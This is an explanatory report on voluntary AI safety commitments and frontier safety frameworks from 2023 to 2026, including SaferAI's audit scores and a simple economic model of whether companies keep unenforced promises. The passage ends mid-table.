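# Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks and Compliance-by-Design

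## Voluntary safety frameworks and compliance-by-design in outline

A voluntary AI safety framework is a published set of safety promises or practices that no law requires a company to adopt. Governments, standards bodies, foundations and AI companies all write them, and most current safety rules for advanced AI are voluntary. Compliance-by-design is the engineering principle that developers should build a rule into a system so that the system cannot easily break it, instead of checking for breaches later or patching the finished product.

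Voluntary safety frameworks and compliance-by-design belong together because a safety promise has no effect until a company changes how it builds, tests or releases a model. A company might keep the same promise by training the model differently, filtering its inputs or monitoring it after launch, and some of these options protect people better than others.

### Kinds of voluntary framework

Pledges to governments are the best-known kind of voluntary framework. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from 15 leading AI companies, seven of which signed in July and the rest by September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups the commitments under three duties: to make sure products are safe before public release, to secure models and systems, and to earn public trust. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations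 on the same issues came into force.

Three years on, companies are still signing new voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits, and reads it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

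A code of conduct sets out general principles of good behaviour for developers, and an outside body may draft it. The newest example, from December 2026, is the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations, drafted these ten principles after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. That headline describes the principles as pledges secured by the UK, which shows how loose the distinction is between a code and a pledge to a government.

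Some frameworks are not even public, so outsiders cannot hold companies to them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that in August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but still had not released it.

A frontier safety framework is a company's own policy on how it will find and limit severe risks from its most capable models. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, more than half of them during that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These policies commonly name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability fixed in advance, and mitigations, which range from restricting access to pausing development. Together, these form an if-then commitment, in which the company promises that if a model reaches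 capability X, it will have safeguard Y in place or hold back. The company usually picks the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and it can rewrite the policy.

### The two main management standards

A management standard is broader than any of these. It describes how an organisation should handle risk in general, whatever it makes or models it uses.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, released the American framework in January 2023 under a 2020 Act of Congress. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation makes named people responsible for AI risk, trains its staff and plans how to retire old systems safely. Under "map", it writes down what a system is for, whom it could harm and how much risk the organisation will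 tolerate, and then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under "measure", it tests the system before deployment and regularly in use. Under "manage", it assigns people and money to the risks it has found.

Organisations may use whichever parts of these functions suit them, as NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist. NIST also does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. A company willing to accept high risk could therefore work through all four functions carefully and release a model that a more cautious company, following the same document, would hold back. NIST deferred its evaluation of whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy and encouraged users to check for themselves.

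The content is also open to political revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and the agency is now preparing a new version. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a companion guide for operators of critical infrastructure.

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, defined roles, a procedure for assessing and treating risks, an impact assessment for each system, internal audits, management reviews and a way to correct failures (ISO, 2023). It follows a "plan-do-check-act" cycle, in which managers set a policy, carry it out, audit the result and fix what went wrong. ISO describes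 the standard as a way to manage risk across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

Unlike a pledge, this standard has outside auditors who can certify that an organisation conforms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate covering four named services in November 2024 and passed a follow-up audit a year later with no findings. Anthropic (2025) announced its own in January 2025, from the certification firm Schellman. Both companies were certified before July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the specialised rules for bodies that audit AI management systems. Until then, certifiers had only general rules. Anthropic's certificate shows that the company has policies, assigned responsibilities and testing procedures, but it contains no measurement of how any particular Claude model behaves.

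### How developers make and release a model

Safeguards can be added at several stages of a model's lifecycle, and the choice of stage matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these stages, starting with data. Developers collect an immense number of examples, largely from the internet, and clean them. At this stage they can already exclude some material, including text that contains dangerous knowledge.

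The next stage is pre-training. The developer runs the data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. When the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly, and over billions or trillions of examples the network learns patterns of language, fact and reasoning. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a useful assistant.

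Developers shape a model's behaviour during post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, often based on human judgements. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes mostly from post-training. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

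Developers still have to turn the finished model into a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers often add a filter, a separate component that blocks harmful requests or answers. They may also add scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it work through a task in steps. A model with scaffolding can serve as an AI agent, which the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines as a system that plans and executes multi-step tasks with relatively little human intervention. Safeguards matter more for an agent than for a chatbot that only produces text, because an agent can mistakenly take actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase.

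Deployment means putting the system to use, either internally or externally. A company may use a new model in its own research for months before any customer sees it, so a promise about what happens "before public release" can fail to cover that period.

A developer can release a model with closed or open weights. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it without the developer's filter, and train it further. The downloaded model has only the safeguards that the developer put in through data and training, and more training may remove even those. After deployment, developers monitor use and update the system, but they can do much less of this for copies that other people run.

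### Building a rule in

A preventive control stops a breach before it happens, while a detective control finds it afterwards. For example, wiring a factory press's safety guard to the motor, so that the press will not start while the guard is open, is a preventive control. Inspection is a detective control. An inspector may discover next month that somebody ran the press with the guard open, and by then a worker may have lost a finger.

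A safeguard can be preventive without being part of the design, though. A filter added to a finished chatbot can stop a harmful answer before it reaches anyone, but the model still produces the answer. Under compliance-by-design, the developer would change the data or the training so that the model does not produce it. For an agent, the developer can instead build written rules into the surrounding system, with a program that checks each action against them before the agent may carry it out. This limits what the model can do without changing the model itself.

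Built-in rules can also fail. A worker in a hurry can tape down the switch on the guard, and a user with a model's weights can try to train away its refusals. Partly for this reason, developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. The same update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

### Three questions about a promise

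Discussions of whether voluntary frameworks "work" tend to conflate three questions, although a yes to one does not settle the others. They are whether the company kept its promise, whether the promise caused the company's conduct, and whether that conduct made the model safer.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made commitments that included publishing safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so. Anthropic met this commitment, but it had first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the summit. The Seoul commitment therefore cannot have caused Anthropic to publish the policy, though it may have made the policy harder to withdraw. A published policy reduces risk only if the company runs the tests it describes, the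 tests detect the dangerous ability, and the safeguard then holds.

A promise can also change what a company does even if the company breaks it. Suppose a company promises to let outsiders test all ten of its models but lets them test only eight, when it would have allowed two without the promise. The promise still led to six extra tests. If the company then ignored everything the testers found, those six tests made no model safer.

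The figure of two in that example is the counterfactual, meaning what the company would have done had it made no promise. Nobody can observe it, so researchers may instead compare a company's conduct before and after it signed, or compare signatories with companies that did not sign. In the first comparison, an improvement after signing may have some other cause, because much else has changed since 2023, including the models, the customers and the law. In the second, careful companies may be more willing to sign, so signatories would look better even if signing changed nothing.

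### What each kind of evidence can show

A framework's text shows what the company promised, but if the wording is vague enough, nobody can tell whether the company kept its promise. Scorecards, which grade companies against a fixed list of criteria, are the main evidence on whether companies keep their promises, but they are based mostly on public documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, above all those in internal use. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments and track them over time. Of the 24 countries it assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

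It is harder to show that a commitment caused a company to act differently. Theory can explain why a company might keep a promise that no one enforces, and when it probably would not, but it cannot establish that any company did. Cases in which a commitment conflicted with a product launch are more revealing, because the company then has to give something up to keep its promise, but there are few of them and outsiders rarely see the whole decision. The closest researchers can get to observing what firms would have done otherwise is a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control bring some firms into a programme and leave similar firms out. The useful natural experiments come from industries older than AI, and how far their findings apply to AI is a matter of judgement.

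Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence about the safety of the model itself. A researcher can train two copies of a model that differ in a single safeguard, attack both and count the failures. Such an experiment cannot show whether any company would adopt the safeguard or keep it under commercial pressure. Product audits provide better evidence on that question, because auditors test what customers receive. Surveys cover many more organisations than audits do, but they rely on what those organisations report about themselves.

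## What the frameworks promise

To check whether a company has kept a safety promise, an outsider needs to know who made it, what it requires, when it is due and who judges the result. Most of the pledges that governments have brokered since 2023 leave at least one of these unspecified. Companies' own frameworks are more detailed, but they leave many important decisions to executives.

### The White House commitments of 2023

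The eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* range from specific duties to general good intentions. In the most specific one, companies promise to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering the safety tests they ran, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies also promise to red-team their models, which means having testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The testers have to include outsiders as well as staff, and they have to examine biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use, bias, and whether a model can copy itself.

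Companies promise to restrict unreleased model weights to staff who need them and to reward people who report flaws. They also promise to join a forum for sharing information about risks, and to develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images, though not text. Two other commitments are so loose that it is hard to see how a large AI company could break them. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and they agree to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

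The scope is narrower than the list suggests. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Every model on sale in July 2023 was therefore exempt from those commitments. It is less clear which later models they cover. If "current" meant July 2023, almost every new flagship model would soon qualify, but if it meant the day of release, a company in second place could keep releasing models without having to report on any of them.

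The September 2023 version, published as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, compares a new model with the same company's best existing model instead. It therefore covers a company's new flagship even if a competitor already has a better model, but leaves out any smaller, cheaper model released alongside the flagship, no matter how many people use it. The White House also added qualifications. For example, companies need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

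Neither version includes a deadline, a penalty or a process for checking compliance. Researchers who later graded the signatories' conduct had to decide for themselves what each commitment required.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding, because each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Anyone could check then whether a company had published one. The British and South Korean governments announced 16 signatories, listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada,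 Mistral AI from France, and Zhipu from China. The number of signatories later rose to 20.

The companies also agreed that a framework should set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, explain how the company chose them, and give examples. It should describe how the company will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if it cannot. In that case, the companies promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all. According to a note to the text, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

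Each company sets its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and judges whether it has crossed them. Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their compliance, so a company could meet this requirement by stating that none do. Companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that outweighs the public benefit. But a company that changes its approach must publish the change and its reasons, a requirement that became important once companies started rewriting their frameworks.

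In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they promised to assess models before making them public, keep testing them throughout their life, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. A July 2025 update added a promise to strengthen assessment of misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it has not published the results, so outsiders have to rely on second-hand reports to judge whether it kept its promise.

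### The American accord of September 2026

The text of the White House testing framework of August 2026 was still secret in September, so outsiders could not tell what it required of companies. The accord that President Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" according to Duball, is public but runs to fewer than 400 words (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

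The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* summarises the four parts as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Companies promise "robust internal controls" in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also promise to give their oversight staff enough authority to make sure models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An "independent external auditor" is to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board is to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

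The September text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary.

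These are the most specific dates in any of the American pledges, but most are deadlines for setting things up. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December and have nothing audited for a long time, because neither the companies nor the task force set a date for auditors to finish. The company also chooses its auditor and writes the minimum standards, so a careful auditor could truthfully report that the company meets them even if they are low.

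The accord's wording on future legislation is also weaker than that of the 2023 commitments. In 2023 the White House called its list "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The accord states that over time "it may make sense" to turn the four steps into law.

### The Paris Declaration and the Dumfries House Principles

Lists of who signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 differ, partly because the organisers kept it open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, with a note that the statement "is being updated". Press reports gave the same six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a later official list, has nine governments (Bahrain, Canada,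 Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the earlier list, without explanation.

Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris accord. Of the six companies in the American accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris one.

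The shutdown clause is the firmest promise developers made in Paris. They commit to having "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down any model operations "within their control", including those of models still in training or used only by the company's own staff. The words "within their control" exclude copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. For those copies, developers promise no particular remedy and only "acknowledge" the risk that users will strip out the safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests.

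Other clauses sound strict but require little. Developers promise to support evaluation by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that currently allows no independent evaluation could argue that it is keeping this promise. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards established or recognised by national authorities, which means little in a country whose authorities have not established or recognised any.

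The declaration comes closest to compliance-by-design in a sentence about incentives, which "can be used to encourage prioritization of safety and security from the design phase". That sentence does not require governments to offer incentives or developers to change their designs.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. None of these commitments has a deadline, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories have no common risk limits.

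The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are vaguer still, and it is unclear whether the companies signed them. LaCasse, following the BBC, says they did. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) instead names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose staff contributed. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, likewise describes ten values drawn up with the companies.

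Under the principles, developers build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", and people remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). "By design" is an aspiration, since it does not refer to any particular method of building a model. The Ditchley Foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and its announcement includes no deadline and no arrangement for checking compliance. Criticising the principles for these omissions would be a little unfair, since they are meant to help people ask the right questions. However, they provide almost no basis for accusing a company of breaking a promise.

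### How a frontier safety framework works

Each Seoul signatory agreed to set out, in its own frontier safety framework, how dangerous a model may become before its developer has to stop. None of these pledges sets that limit.

A company first chooses which risks to cover. Most companies cover two to four, usually from among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. The company then sets a capability threshold for each risk. One of Meta's thresholds, for example, is a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help.

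The company then tests its models against the threshold. Simple questions may not reveal everything a model can do, so good testers also give it tools, train it further and try many different prompts. They have to repeat the tests because a model can improve between rounds.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) sorts the safeguards required above a threshold into three groups. Containment measures, such as encryption and access controls, stop people from stealing the model's weights. Deployment measures, such as filters and refusal training, stop people from misusing the model. Assurance processes are supposed to provide evidence that the model itself will not cause harm, even if it can.

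The whole if-then commitment is a pair of measurements. One is a key risk indicator, which tracks how dangerous the model is, and the other is a key control indicator, which tracks how well the safeguards work. If R is the measured danger and C the measured strength of the safeguards, the company chooses two numbers, r and c, and promises:

- If R is below r, carry on.
- If R reaches r, proceed only if C is at least c.
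- If R reaches r and C is below c, pause until C reaches c.

Suppose a company picks Meta's hacking scenario as r. For c, it might require that attackers get past the model's safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts. If testers found that the model could break into the network and that attackers got past its safeguards in 5% of attempts, the company would have to hold the model back.

The company still needs to justify those two numbers. It does this by setting a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it is willing to accept, and arguing that a model with danger r and safeguards c stays below it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance of causing more than $500 million in economic damage per year. Without a tolerance, the company may be following thresholds that are far too lax.

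A company can also leave a safety margin. A July 2025 model framework for Chinese developers, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A developer that approaches a yellow line adds protection and oversight before going further, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release.

### The SaferAI audit

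SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, graded the frameworks of the 12 companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish one. Its researchers adapted their 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

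Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A score of 0% means the company did not mention the subject, 50% means it addressed the subject moderately but left important gaps, and 100% means it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores. SaferAI published its reasons for every score.

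| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
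| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of all peers combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

In the last row, SaferAI combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion, as if one company had copied every leading practice from its peers. That imaginary company would score 54%, three times the median. In many cases, companies lost points for not promising something that a competitor had already promised, so the low scores aren't only the result of SaferAI asking for things that no AI company could promise.

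The gap is widest in governance, where the combined score is 75% and the median 20%. Board committees, risk officers and internal audits are old practices in banking and aviation, and a company could adopt them quickly. But seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. In risk analysis, even the combined score is only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

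Mitigations for loss of control were especially weak, with a median score of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on committing to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The frameworks did better on procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. They are clearer about who makes that decision than about what would stop a model from going ahead.

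### Discretionary wording

Much of the problem comes from words such as "may" and "appropriate". The audit's highest score for a promise to pause was 50%, which four companies received. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, but did not address withdrawing a model that customers already use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". xAI decides which risks are unjustifiable, and even then it does not commit to a shutdown.

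Two promises about when a company will re-examine its models show the difference between vague and checkable wording. Google DeepMind's promise, in version 3.0 of its framework, covers its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The promise from Naver, a South Korean internet company, covers tests of its models' capabilities.

| Clause | Google DeepMind: updating safety cases | Naver: repeating evaluations |
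|---|---|---|
| Condition | "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold |
| Duty | The company "may" update the safety case | The company evaluates the model |
| Who decides whether the condition applies | Google DeepMind | Nobody needs to for the three-month rule; Naver for the sixfold rule |
| Clear breach | None | Three months without an evaluation |

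Google DeepMind could leave a safety case unchanged for years without breaking its promise. Even if it decided that an update was necessary, the word "may" would allow it to do nothing. Anyone who knew the dates of Naver's evaluations, however, could tell whether it had kept its three-month rule. Naver's sixfold rule is weaker, since the company could argue about how to measure performance.

Naver's wording alone does not make its models safer. Naver could run a poor test on schedule every three months, and outsiders cannot verify the timing unless Naver discloses the test dates. One good clause also does little for a framework as a whole. Naver scored 90% on this criterion but 10% overall.

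Several companies also measure their risks relative to their competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI graded allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little extra risk. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

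Such clauses have a reasonable justification. If a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, a careful company adds little safety by withholding its own model, and it loses customers to less careful competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar argument against fixed thresholds. But if every company has a clause like this, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them, and each can lower its safeguards without breaking the wording of its promise.

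### Missing risk tolerances

Every company in the audit scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining what they meant. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined none of those terms.

A few companies were more precise about the size of a disaster. xAI's figure was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither company gave a probability, and without one these figures do little to limit the risk a company can accept. Two companies could have identical frameworks that promise to guard against 1,000 deaths, while one accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other accepted 1 in 10, which is a hundred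 times as much risk.

The safeguards have the same problem. No company scored above 10% on setting a numerical standard for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attackers. In terms of the if-then commitment, most companies describe r roughly, describe c even more roughly, and have published no argument that the two together keep the risk low enough.

NIST and the Seoul signatories both left each organisation to set its own acceptable level of risk. The developers' frameworks were the obvious place to state that level, but outsiders will usually not find it there.

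Some vagueness is understandable, because nobody knows how to calculate the yearly probability that a new model will help someone build a weapon, and a made-up figure could create false confidence. A company could still describe the outcomes it considers intolerable and how it chose them. Meta did roughly that by listing specific catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk, and received 75% on one criterion for it.

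### What the scores leave out

SaferAI graded companies' published commitments, so a high score is not evidence of safe conduct. A company with excellent private procedures would score badly if its public document was short, while a detailed framework would score well even if the company ignored it. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, which is a public report on a model's tests and limits. Stelling and colleagues mention this lapse when describing the limitations of their own method.

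They also graded whether a process was present, not whether it was any good. A company could earn points for a clearly defined threshold even if it was set so high that a model would be dangerous long before reaching it. A promise of outside audits earns points even if the auditor knows little about AI.

The rankings depend on this choice of evidence. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because Meta had written more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring its models after release. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

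Companies with less powerful models may also find strict promises easier to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, came third overall and scored 90% for promising annual external audits. SaferAI, which scored the frameworks, disclosed that it had helped write G42's, so a high score was to be expected.

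Finally, the 65 criteria describe what SaferAI would expect of a mature high-risk industry, but AI companies have been writing these frameworks only since 2023. A score of 18% does not mean a company takes 18% of the precautions it should. The comparisons between companies and the quotations behind each score are more informative than the percentages.

### Revised frameworks

Some companies have weakened their frameworks. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that committed it to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version dropped this commitment and said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to a statement that it "may" do so. It removed the draft's specific capability thresholds a month after releasing Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded them.

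Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, the company promised that each safety case "will be updated" as it red-teamed its models and revised its view of the threats, which is much firmer than the clause in the table above. It also gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration and named the internal councils that would review decisions. Version 3.0 has no figure for the acceleration and refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Even after these changes, Google DeepMind was the only company in the audit to cover all four main kinds of risk.

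xAI and Google had promised in Seoul to publish their reasons for changes of approach. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weakened clauses, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. A company may have good reasons for a change, such as discovering that an old threshold measured the wrong thing. But unless it explains the change, outsiders cannot tell whether it had such a reason or moved the threshold because its next model was about to cross it.

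OpenAI's early framework included a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but the version SaferAI graded did not. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, removing its promise to pause unilaterally and publishing a long explanation. SaferAI's audit gave its highest score to Anthropic's May 2025 version, which is no longer in force.

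## Why a company would keep a promise that no one enforces

A company that writes its own safety framework can also ignore or rewrite it, usually without paying a fine. It may keep its promises anyway, because customers, staff or investors could discover a breach, or a scandal could lead to stricter laws. But keeping a promise can mean delaying a model while competitors sell theirs. Economists can use theory to identify when the delay is worth it.

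### The decision as an inequality

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until a certain safeguard works, and the safeguard is not ready. If the company cares only about money, it will keep the promise when:

p × (L + F) + V ≥ C

Here p is the chance that outsiders catch a breach, L is the cost of damage to the company's reputation, F is any fine, V is the value to the company of preventing stricter laws, and C is the cost of delay.

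For a large developer, F is currently tiny. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The maximum fine therefore equals about eight minutes of revenue, and maximum fines for 100 violations would equal about 13 hours.

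Revenue overstates the cost of delaying one model, though, because customers keep paying for the company's existing models and some of the new model's sales are postponed rather than lost. Suppose a two-week delay costs a company of Anthropic's size 5% of its revenue for those two weeks, or about $130 million. The 5% and all the other figures in this example, except the fine, are illustrative.

If the damage to the company's reputation would be $200 million, the value of heading off stricter law is $20 million, and the chance of being caught is 30%, the left side of the inequality is:

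0.3 × ($200 million + $1 million) + $20 million ≈ $80 million

This is less than $130 million, so the company releases the model early. If the chance of being caught were 60%, the left side would be about $141 million and the company would wait. The break-even point is about 55%. Abolishing the fine would make almost no difference in either case. With a 30% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be about $167 million to change the decision. SB 53's rules on disclosure and whistleblowers may therefore matter more than its penalties, because they make breaches easier to catch.

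The length of the delay matters even more. On the same assumptions, a 60-day delay would cost about $550 million, while the left side would be only $221 million even if the company were certain to be caught. The company would therefore keep its promise if the safeguard were two weeks from ready but break it if the safeguard were two months away, which is probably when the promise matters most.

Damage to reputation is the hardest of these figures to estimate. A business that buys a coding assistant may not care whether the developer finished its bioweapons tests, but some of the developer's own researchers may care enough to resign. Executives may also care about safety for its own sake, and would then accept a longer delay than the inequality predicts.

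### Two companies in a race

The cost of delay also depends on competitors, because customers can switch to a newer model as well as to a cheaper one. Anthropic disclosed that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may be part of the reason.

Suppose companies A and B have made the same promise, and neither has its safeguard ready. If both delay, each loses $10 million, because customers have no newer model to switch to. If only one releases early, it gains $120 million and the other loses $150 million. If both release early, neither wins many customers, and each loses $20 million through price cuts and accidents. A company that releases early also faces an expected penalty of about $60 million, from a 30% chance of being caught and losing $201 million. The table includes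 that penalty but leaves out the value of preventing a law.

| Illustrative payoffs, in millions of dollars | B delays | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A: −10, B: −10 | A: −150, B: +60 |
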